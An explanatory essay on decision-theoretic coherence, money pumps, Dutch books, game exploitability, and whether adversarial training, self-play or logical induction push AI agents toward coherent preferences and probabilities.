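# Adversarial exploitation and self-play as pressures toward coherence beyond the training distribution

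## What do coherence and exploitability mean?

In decision theory, coherence is a kind of consistency. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Its preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, and its probabilities are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of probability. Philosophers and economists have long argued that an opponent who finds an inconsistency can offer trades or bets that the agent will accept and lose money on. Frank Ramsey made this point about probabilities in passing in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson and colleagues published an early version for preferences in 1955.

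The argument interests AI researchers because it might help them predict what trained systems will be like. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI would face some pressure toward coherence, though perhaps too little to matter in practice. The strength of the pressure depends largely on its source. Training on a fixed set of examples corrects only the inconsistencies that those examples expose. An exploiter, meaning any opponent, trader or attack that searches for an agent's weaknesses and profits from them, can expose inconsistencies that the examples miss. Whether that search forces an agent to become coherent is partly a question for decision theory and partly for game theory, which measure different things.

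### The axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory deals with lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. A sure outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms for an agent's preferences among lotteries.

Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. An indifferent agent satisfies this axiom, but an agent with no view on how the options compare does not. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a short book defending the axioms, illustrates the difference with an apple and an orange. If an agent is indifferent between them, any small improvement to the apple will make it prefer the apple. If the agent cannot compare them, it may still be unable to rank them after the improvement.

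An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, it also likes C at least as much as A.

The independence axiom requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A still does so when each is mixed, with the same probability, into a lottery with the same other prize, C. People often break this axiom, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. In one example, one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. People first choose between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the sure $2,400. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. The two problems differ only in the prize on one block of 66 tickets, which is $2,400 in the first problem and nothing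 in the second. Within each problem that prize is the same for both options, so by independence it should not affect the choice.

Continuity requires that if an agent ranks B between A and C, it is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. So no outcome can be so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in exchange for something better. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, but they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

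In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that these four axioms are equivalent to something that looks much more demanding. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery L, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Theorists call a result of this form a representation theorem. The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The choice of zero and unit is free, as with temperature scales, but the agent's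 preferences then fix every other utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that an agent whom a theorist can represent as maximizing expected utility need not really have those utilities, since other representations fit the same preferences. A program could satisfy all four axioms without containing any number that stands for utility. AI Impacts, drawing on the AI researcher Rohin Shah, adds that any record of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because the agent might value exactly that history above all others. A useful test of coherence therefore has to specify in advance what counts as an outcome, such as a sum of money or a win at Go.

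### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Suppose also that the agent will pay one cent to trade what it has for something it prefers.

The agent starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers B for C and a cent, and the agent accepts again. Finally, the trader offers A for B and a cent, and the agent accepts. It now holds A again but is three cents poorer. Repeating the cycle a hundred times costs it $3. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

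In Gustafsson's version, a dean charges a professor $20 for each swap among three employment contracts, and the professor ends up with his original offer and $60 less. Gustafsson notes that the agent must be willing to pay at least a little for an option it strictly prefers and, in this simple form, must consider each trade in isolation. An agent that knew the whole sequence in advance could reason backwards, see that accepting the second trade leads to the third and so to A at a loss, and keep C instead. Gustafsson constructs other sequences that exploit agents with this kind of foresight, though philosophers still dispute whether such arguments establish the axioms.

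He adds that the trader must not rely on knowledge that the agent lacks, a condition that matters for any experiment on exploitation. If someone sells a painting cheaply to a dealer who has recognised the artist, the seller loses money through ignorance, and this is not evidence of inconsistent preferences.

### A Dutch book

The corresponding trick for probabilities uses bets. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It then considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, the agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains, so it loses 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss is called a Dutch book.

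If the agent had said 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have reversed the bets, buying both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collecting $1. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless the two numbers add up to exactly 1. That requirement follows from the axioms of probability: no probability is negative, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities.

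The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that if an agent's betting prices violate any of the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Conversely, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that if the prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called probabilities that avoid a Dutch book "coherent".

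Coherence in this sense does not require accurate beliefs. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to rain in the Sahara and 0.1 to no rain is coherent. It would have some chance of winning each bet, but would lose a great deal to anyone who knows the climate. Incoherence alone does not cause a loss, because the agent can refuse to bet. A careless bookmaker could even take the wrong side of the bets and give the agent a sure gain.

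### Exploitability in games

Game theorists have a measure of how much an opponent can take from an agent that doesn't rely on either set of axioms. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The usual example is rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round.

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, take a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best response to an opponent is the strategy that does best against that particular, fixed opponent, and here it takes only a little arithmetic to find:

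| Reply | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Always scissors | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Always playing paper wins ten cents a round on average, or about $100 over a thousand rounds, and no mixture of rock, paper and scissors does better.

An agent's exploitability is the amount the best possible opponent can win from it above the value of the game. The value is what a player can expect when both sides play as well as possible. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, so the 40/30/30 player has an exploitability of 0.1. A player who chooses each gesture a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every reply earns nothing against it on average. When both players do this, each is playing a best response to the other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. But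 a best response can be very easy to beat. Always playing paper wins an average of ten cents a round from the 40/30/30 player, but loses a dollar a round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

Rock-paper-scissors contains a cycle like the one in the money pump, but it belongs to the rules of the game. A player who cares only about winning dollars can play repeatedly and still have coherent preferences.

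Published exploitability figures use different conventions. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the definition above, for one player at a time. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall over both players. It also describes an agent that was much more exploitable than its results against another program suggested. The agent trained with a standard learning algorithm for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. It lost 0.72 points a game to a program trained by a stronger method. But best responses would have won a total of 4.78 points from it over the two seats, slightly more than the 4.74 they would have won from a player choosing moves at random.

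Exploitability is a crude measure at the high end of the scale. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can win. Researchers can't compute exploitability exactly for large games, because finding a true best response means working through every position, and Go has around 10^170 decision points. Instead, they freeze the agent, train an opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent wins. The result is a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more.

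### Passive training, self-play and adversarial training

An agent that could lose money will not necessarily change. According to AI Impacts, it would reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss was large enough to merit attention, the prospect of loss moved it toward coherence, and it could alter its own preferences. An outsider with power over the agent, such as its developer, could also reform it under similar conditions. Training gives the developer this power. When a program does badly on an example or loses a game, the training algorithm adjusts it, whether or not the program has anything like a wish to improve. Which failures the algorithm corrects depends on which situations come up in training.

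An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training, weighted by how often each occurs. In passive training, this distribution does not depend on the agent's weaknesses. A spam filter trained on last year's mail, for example, is not penalized for mistakes that none of that mail provoked.

In adversarial training, a person or program chooses inputs or opponents that make the current agent fail, and the agent then trains on them. For the spam filter, this would mean writing messages that get past the current version, labelling them as spam, retraining the filter on them, and then attacking the new version, so that the training examples change as the filter's weaknesses change.

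Self-play is training in which an agent improves by playing against copies or past versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among self-play's successes. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error for a reward.) With two competing agents, the usual procedure is to freeze one while the other adapts to it, and then swap (*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each side may adapt too closely to its current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, so developers often keep a pool of past versions to play against. Whether the process settles on an unbeatable strategy depends on the game and the method. Self-play is somewhere between the other two kinds of training, because the opponent gets harder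 to beat as the agent improves, but nobody has picked it for its ability to find the agent's particular faults.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

An agent may have coherent preferences, coherent probabilities, or a strategy that no opponent can beat, which means its exploitability is zero. Writers often conflate these properties, but having one does not by itself imply having another.

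The 40/30/30 player might rank every gamble over dollars by its expected value and hold probabilities that add up correctly. If he believes that his opponent picks gestures at random, 40/30/30 looks as good to him as any other mixture. He still loses an average of ten cents a round to an opponent who always plays paper. A program that picks each gesture with equal probability is safe from every opponent at that game, but the same program might quote 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, or pay to trade contracts A, B and C in a circle.

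Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given, so an agent can satisfy their axioms and still have incoherent probabilities for events without stated odds, such as rain tomorrow. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. He considered options whose results depend on uncertain events with no stated odds, and proved that preferences satisfying his own, longer list of axioms determine a single coherent set of probabilities. These are the probabilities implied by the agent's choices, which may differ from the ones it states. A program could satisfy Savage's axioms in all its choices and still, when asked, give probabilities for rain and no rain that add up to 1.2.

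## Why might an opponent find what training data misses?

Passive training tries to minimize the average loss over the training distribution, while adversarial training tries to minimize the loss in whatever situation the exploiter picks. An inconsistency that barely affects the average can account for most of the loss in that situation.

### The two training objectives

For passive training, the objective is

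min over θ: E[ℓ(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

Here θ stands for the program's adjustable numbers, which determine how it behaves, and x is a single situation, such as an email to classify or a trade to accept or refuse. The loss ℓ(θ, x) measures how badly the program does in that situation, D is the training distribution, and E means the average over situations from D.

Language models are first trained to predict human writing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes this stage as minimizing the average of −log s(x), where x is a piece of human writing and s(x) is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is smaller when the model gives the text a higher probability. The text does not change in response to the model's weaknesses.

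When a program trains against an exploiter, the average gives way to a maximum:

min over θ: max ℓ(θ, x), with x chosen from X

X is the set of situations the exploiter can bring about, and the maximum is reached in the one where the program does worst, however rarely that situation occurs in ordinary life. Each change to θ may change which situation is worst. A real exploiter seldom finds the true maximum, so the program usually trains on the worst case the exploiter found.

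*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies this to the probabilities a language model states. The exploiter chooses a set of bets, and the model's loss is the profit those bets guarantee whatever turns out to be true. The largest such profit per unit staked is called the arbitrage profit, and it is zero if the probabilities are coherent. For the agent that gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain, it is 10 cents per dollar staked, because half of a $1 ticket on each costs the agent 60 cents in total and pays 50 cents in any weather. Dragonevskiy proves that the arbitrage profit can be positive even for a model that predicts its training text perfectly.

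### A one-in-a-million cycle

Consider again the agent that pays a cent for each swap as it goes from A to C to B and back to A. Suppose that such a swap arises in one training trade in a million, and count each one as a cent lost. The cycle then adds

0.000001 × 1 cent = 0.000001 cents

to the average loss per trade. An exploiter who offers the swap every time takes a whole cent per trade, which is a million times as much. In a billion training trades the swap would come up about a thousand times and cost the agent $10 altogether. The exploiter could take the same $10 in a thousand trades.

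Given enough time, training might remove a cycle that loses only a millionth of a cent per trade on average, if doing so had no side effects. But suppose the repair makes the agent lose an extra thousandth of a cent on each ordinary trade. On average, the repair then costs a thousand times what it saves, so passive training favors keeping the cycle. Against the exploiter, the same repair cuts the agent's loss from a cent per trade to a thousandth of a cent. If the swap never comes up in training, the cycle adds nothing to the average loss, and it will disappear only if the agent happens to lose it while learning something else.

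Testing an agent on random examples also tends to miss rare failures. A tester needs about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million case. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much faster a directed search can find failures. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling and then started it in random poses. It fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so rarely that a tester could easily conclude it never fell.

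They also built an adversary that learned from earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid which poses tended to lead to a fall. It then tried the most dangerous-looking poses and typically found a fall within about 33 attempts. For a simulated car meant to avoid walls, random testing took about 1,000 attempts to find a crash, while the adversary took five.

These falls and crashes were not failures of coherence in either sense. The adversary picked its poses from the same distribution as the random tests, so the experiment covers failures that are rare in the data, not absent from it. The method also relies on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the finished one. Still, a gap of several thousandfold suggests that the million-to-one ratio in the trading example is not just an artifact of the arithmetic.

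### Who expects the pressure, and in what form

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design from von Neumann's work on economics, which in practice means an agent that maximizes expected utility. He thought it hard to argue that a system that had evolved in a complicated way would happen to obey a list of axioms, so he tried to show that breaking them leads an agent to waste resources. He used the word "vulnerability" for anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefit by the agent's own values. For example, someone with circular preferences among three cities will waste petrol driving between them even if nobody is trying to exploit him.

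Opponents add to the danger because they look for such weaknesses. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a March 2008 talk, describes adversaries who find an agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money, which pushes it toward rational behaviour. He thinks natural selection works similarly, but only on situations that occur. In an earlier talk, Omohundro (2007) recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring.

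Omohundro's argument relies mostly on the agent's foresight and less on pressure from exploiters. He says that economics and evolution can act only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. He expects a self-improving AI to go further because it can inspect its own design and remove weaknesses that nobody has used yet. An agent that lacks this foresight, or can't rewrite itself, might end up more like the bird.

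Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, makes a version of the argument that relies less on self-inspection. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an agent with circular preferences spends $150 on three taxi rides that bring it back to where it started. Recognizing this as a problem requires no knowledge of decision theory. The agent may notice the waste, its programmers may object to it, or a training algorithm may reward the agent for staying at home. Yudkowsky therefore expects any strong and general process of improvement to remove such losses.

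He concludes only that people won't be able to predict any particular large incoherence in a highly optimized agent. If people can easily spot a fault, so can the agent or whatever process is improving it. But he allows that some training method might produce a very capable agent and yet be sure to overlook one form of incoherence, which would remain unless the agent later removed it. Passive training is an obvious candidate, since it can teach an agent a great deal while rarely presenting the trades that would expose a preference cycle.

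Neither argument explains in much detail how an agent's losses lead to greater coherence. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) describes three routes: an agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, the designers or selection processes that produce it may have an incentive to make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Training against an exploiter uses the second route. Competition can raise the average coherence of the surviving agents without changing any of them, because an agent that goes bankrupt leaves the market with its preferences intact. Levine's recent version of the argument uses this third route. He suggests that competition may select for agents that behave as if they were maximizing something, even if nobody designed them to.

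Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it had for $5. An observer could invent preferences that justify all three choices, but if the program's actual preferences include keeping the user's money, it has a reason to change. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure to change is, and notes that people still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Their persistence is weak evidence about software, which a developer can alter much more easily than evolution can alter a brain.

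### Who would run the money pump?

All of these arguments raise the question of who would actually money-pump a very capable AI. Most money pumps look contrived, and everyday life rarely offers the right trades in the right order. An agent is most likely to meet one in financial markets, but it could learn to be careful with shares and bonds and stay careless about everything else. To become coherent, an agent must also give up one of the preferences in each cycle, and it may care more about keeping that preference than about losing a few cents.

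Bostrom (2012) similarly argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by having incoherent probabilities if it doesn't expect to meet "savvy bookies" or has a policy of never betting. It may also gain, because keeping every belief consistent takes effort.

These doubts are easier to assess if one follows the money from the exploiter's first search to the agent's eventual reform. Five things have to be true:

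1. An exploiter exists.
2. It finds the inconsistency.
3. It can bring about the situation in which the agent loses.
4. It profits from doing so.
5. The loss changes the agent.

Bostrom's agent is safe from exploitation because nobody is there to bet with it, or because it won't bet. Where exploiters exist, they may struggle to find the inconsistency, since agents' preferences aren't public. With 100 options there are 161,700 sets of three, and any of them could contain a preference cycle. The humanoid experiment gives some reason to think that a search can find rare faults without checking every case, if it has clues about where to look.

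An opponent may have to set up the situation deliberately. Arbital's example is a variant of Allais's choices. An agent holds a ticket on a random number from 00 to 99, and a switch determines what the ticket pays. With the switch at A, the ticket pays $1 million if the number is 90 or higher, and with the switch at B, it pays $5 million if the number is 91 or higher. The agent prefers B at these odds and pays a cent to move the switch from A to B.

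A trader then rolls a die for the first digit only. If it comes up 9, the agent can have a sure $1 million at A or a 90% chance of $5 million at B. Like many people, it now prefers the sure million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. If the first digit is anything else, the ticket is worthless under both settings and the agent has wasted its first cent. Either way, it ends up one or two cents worse off than if it had left the switch alone. But the trader has to control the switch and offer the second trade between the two rolls, and a set of ordinary examples is unlikely to include that.

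Exploitation may also be unprofitable. If it costs $1,000 to find a cycle that earns a cent per trade, an exploiter needs 100,000 trades to break even, and the agent may stop trading before then. Even a profitable exploiter may not change how an agent behaves if the agent accepts the loss. Bales (2023) observes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that exploiters must know an agent's preferences and be willing and able to use them.

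A developer can create some of these conditions by building an attacking program and training her agent against it. She can reward the attacker with points, so it will go after weaknesses that no trader would profit from exploiting. The training algorithm then changes the agent when it loses. So the lack of real-world swindlers is a good reason to doubt that markets will make an AI coherent, but a much weaker reason to doubt that adversarial training could.

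A designer can't guarantee that an attacker will find an inconsistency in the agent or be able to exploit it, because the attacker can use only the moves she has given it. An attacker that can bet only on the weather won't discover that the agent has circular preferences about employment contracts.

### Local patch or general repair

If all five conditions hold and the agent changes, the change may be a local patch, which stops one exploit and leaves the agent's other inconsistencies in place. Or it may be a general repair, which removes a whole class of inconsistencies, including ones that nobody has exploited. The value of exploiters as a source of coherence depends almost entirely on which of these happens.

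The agent that trades from A to C to B and back to A could stop losing money in several ways. It could refuse to deal with that trader, or refuse a third swap in a row, but these patches leave its preferences unchanged. It could also reverse one preference, say by coming to prefer A to C. That breaks the cycle but can create another. Suppose the agent also prefers C to D and D to A. Before the patch, it ranked these three consistently, with C first, then D, then A. After the patch, it prefers A to C, C to D and D to A, which is a new cycle that an exploiter can use.

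To rule out all cycles, the agent could give every option a number and accept a trade only if the number goes up. This works for three options or for 161,700 sets of three, because a number can't keep rising and return to where it began. Omohundro (2007) argues that an agent gives up little by representing its preferences this way and removes every circular preference at once. He contrasts this with evolution, which "only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited".

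A patch lowers the loss in the situation that the exploiter used, but it may hardly change the second objective, the maximum loss over all of X. Enough patches will fix the agent if X contains only a few bad situations. But if X contains millions, or if patches keep creating new ones, the agent can train for a very long time and remain about as exploitable as before.

An agent that loses money to an exploiter might learn a general rule, or it might only learn to refuse particular trades. One consistent rule may be simpler to learn than a long list of exceptions, and an agent that has lost money in many different cycles might pick it up. Yudkowsky adds that an advanced agent could see the pattern behind its losses, as the people who proved the theorems did. But training favours whatever reduces the training loss, and refusing the swap the trader offers most often reduces it right away. Nothing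 in the objective favours learning the general rule unless the exploiter keeps returning with new trades.

Even a general repair would have limits. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computing for any real agent. In his example, an agent may give a low probability that a mathematical theorem is true, then later give a higher probability that the theorem and a certain helpful lemma are both true, because the mention of the lemma has shown it how a proof might go. The answers look incoherent, since two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone, but the agent never held both probabilities at the same time.

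To tell whether retraining patched the agent or repaired it, a researcher has to let a new exploiter search for a different way to beat it, because either change would stop the old exploit. If the new exploiter wins as easily as the old one did, the training produced a patch. If winning takes much more effort, the result is less clear, because the remaining faults may be fewer or may only be harder to find.

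## What do theorems say about agents that cannot be exploited?

Retraining an agent against each new exploiter can go on forever without making the agent any harder to beat. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, and its developer trains a new version to beat it. The new version always plays paper, the next always plays scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. The developer sees each version win every round against the one before, even though the fourth version is the same as the first.

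Self-play has this problem when the agent trains only against its latest version. Mathematicians found in 1951 that players in two-player zero-sum games can avoid it by each responding to the whole history of play.

### Averaging over past play

George Brown proposed a method called fictitious play. In each round, both players look at every move the opponent has made so far and play the best response to that mixture. Suppose two players start with rock and, when two gestures look equally good, stick with the one they played last. Paper is the best response to rock, so they both switch to paper and play it for three rounds. By then paper is so common that scissors does better, and they play scissors for six rounds, followed by nine of rock, twelve of paper and so on. The mixture of all their moves gets closer and closer to a third of each:

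| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per round from this mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | $1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | $0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | $0.30 |
| 64 | 44% | 23% | 33% | $0.11 |
| 14,851 | 34% | 33% | 33% | $0.007 |

Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the players' average play converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. But her theorem covers only the average. Both players still repeat one gesture for longer and longer runs before switching, and an opponent who knew the method could beat them in every round. A developer therefore has to use the average itself, for instance by keeping every past version and choosing one at random before each game.

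Convergence can also be extremely slow. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's possible winnings after t rounds shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least this fast. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten strategies per player, in which the winnings shrink like 1/t^(1/3) even though no ties occur after the first move. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the rate is 1/t^(1/k). The game for k = 8 has 76 strategies per player, and halving the winnings takes 256 times as many rounds.

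Robinson's theorem also depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, average play may never settle down.

### Growing a pool of opponents

The double oracle method reaches equilibrium by a different route. Each player keeps a pool of strategies, which starts small, and the method repeats three steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which both players may use only the strategies in their pools.
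2. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture among all the strategies in the full game.
3. Add those responses to the pools.

The method stops when neither player has a response that improves on the current mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if both pools contain only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pools, both players choose paper in equilibrium, and the best response is scissors. With all three gestures, the equilibrium is a third of each, and the method stops because no response does better. In this example it had to list every strategy, which would be infeasible in chess. It saves work only when the equilibrium needs few strategies.

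Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to large games as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each strategy in the pool is a neural network. To add one, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train a new network against opponents drawn at random from the current mixture, then simulates games between the new network and the old ones to estimate the payoffs. The choice of mixture determines the kind of self-play. Training against only the latest network produces the cycle from rock to paper to scissors. An equal mixture of all past networks gives a form of fictitious play, which researchers had already adapted to games with several moves (*Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, 2026). An equilibrium mixture gives the double oracle method.

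PSRO loses the double oracle method's guarantee of reaching equilibrium, because reinforcement learning can fail to find a better response even when one exists. Training is also slow, and each new network may have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a faster version that fixes the number of levels of response in advance and trains them all in parallel, against slightly outdated copies of one another. Training then ends on schedule, whether or not the networks are close to equilibrium.

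Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning mostly improves a network through small adjustments, so self-play can get stuck at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side but a very different strategy would win. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, yet it was still well short of a true equilibrium after self-play.

### What an exact equilibrium leaves open

Suppose training did reach an exact equilibrium. The agent's exploitability would then be zero, and against any opponent it would average at least the value of the game. It could still play very badly in places. Consider a small game in which the agent chooses a quiet or a sharp opening, and whatever it wins comes out of the opponent's pocket:

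| Agent's opening | Opponent's reply | Agent's second move | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Hold | none | $0 |
| Quiet | Blunder | Punish | +$10 |
| Quiet | Blunder | Coast | $0 |
| Quiet | Blunder | Fumble | −$3 |
| Sharp | Attack | Defend | −$2 |
| Sharp | Attack | Collapse | −$100 |

If both sides play well, the agent opens quietly, the opponent holds, and no money changes hands, so the value of the game is zero. The sharp opening is a mistake because it loses at least $2.

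Suppose an agent always opens quietly, never punishes a blunder, and would defend badly if attacked. No opponent can win money from it, since the opponent's options after a quiet opening are to hold or blunder, and both lead to $0. Its exploitability is therefore zero, the same as for an agent that punishes blunders and defends well. But against an opponent who blunders in one game out of five, the better agent wins an average of $2 a game, while this one wins nothing. Its choice of $0 over $10 after a blunder is inconsistent with any utility function that increases with money.

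Zero exploitability limits how badly the agent can respond to a blunder. If it responded badly enough, an opponent could blunder on purpose and win $3 every game. So the agent can lose everything it gained from the blunder, but no more. Zero exploitability puts no limit on how badly the agent can play after the sharp opening, because it never plays that opening and so never loses the $100 it would lose there. If a software fault made it play the sharp opening in one game in a hundred, playing badly afterwards would cost it an average of $1 a game, while a sound defence would cost two cents.

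Game theorists have stricter standards, such as subgame perfection, which requires best play from every position, including those that never come up. But no opponent can profit from an agent that falls short only in positions its own strategy avoids, so exploitation puts no pressure on it to improve there. Lanctot and colleagues similarly warn that networks that train against equilibrium mixtures can't learn to handle parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. To compensate, their method gives every network in the pool at least a small chance of being the opponent.

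### Betting against a reasoner with limited time

The Dutch book theorems set a standard for probabilities that no real agent could meet. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a fully coherent agent must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit and gives a 7 a probability of 10% is open to a Dutch book. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*, to exploit an agent, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

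Checking coherence is hard even when the claims involve no arithmetic. Suppose an agent states probabilities for claims built from simple yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not". The probabilities are coherent if a total probability of 1 can be spread over the possible combinations of facts so that each claim gets its stated probability. With 30 facts there are about a billion combinations, and with 100 there are about 10^30. Clever methods often avoid listing them all, but no known method is fast in every case.

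For example, an agent that gives each of its claims probability 1 is coherent only if all the claims can be true at once. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, which most computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Arithmetic is harder still, because no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Exploiters face the same difficulty, which gives the agent some protection.

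Garrabrant and colleagues build protection against exploitation into their definition. Each day, their agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so the price serves as the agent's probability. A slow process publishes more theorems over time. Traders buy and sell at the agent's prices, and a trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

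The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the agent. A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means not yet ruled out by the published theorems. Suppose the agent priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof came out on day 100, the trader would have risked about $50. After that, it would have a certain profit of 50 cents on every share, for a total of $500 after a thousand days, and the total would keep growing.

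Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. If the agent knows one trader's strategy, it can search for prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. The trader may still buy at a price very close to $1 or sell at one very close to $0, but it gains almost nothing by doing so. Such prices exist because the model requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither. The algorithm runs every efficient trader under a series of budgets and combines these budgeted traders into one, with less weight on those further down its list. It then sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, and so less than a dollar in total.

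The criterion implies that every price converges to a limit and that the limiting prices are coherent probabilities. Theorems get probability 1, statements that contradict them get 0, and if A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities. The proof uses a hypothetical trader for each possible fault. If the price of "A or B" stayed two cents away from the sum of the prices of A and B, some efficient trader could collect about two cents a day forever.

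The agent becomes coherent in some ways much sooner. For example, a computer program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take enormously longer to run on each successive input. Long before anyone could run it on the nth input, the agent will have learned the pattern from earlier cases, and its probabilities for the three outputs will add up to nearly 1, even though it may have no idea which output is correct. The agent learns to respect any logical relationship of this kind, as long as an efficient program can list the cases.

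The agent may still be badly incoherent on any particular day, though. If someone set all its prices to zero on day 23, it would still meet the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in one day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent that, on day 17, assigns a probability of 0.12 to two statements both being true but only 0.01 to one of those statements being true. A trader could sell a share in the pair for 12 cents, buy a share in the single statement for one cent, and keep at least 11 cents whichever statements turned out to be true. This is an ordinary Dutch book, but a single limited profit isn't exploitation in their sense.

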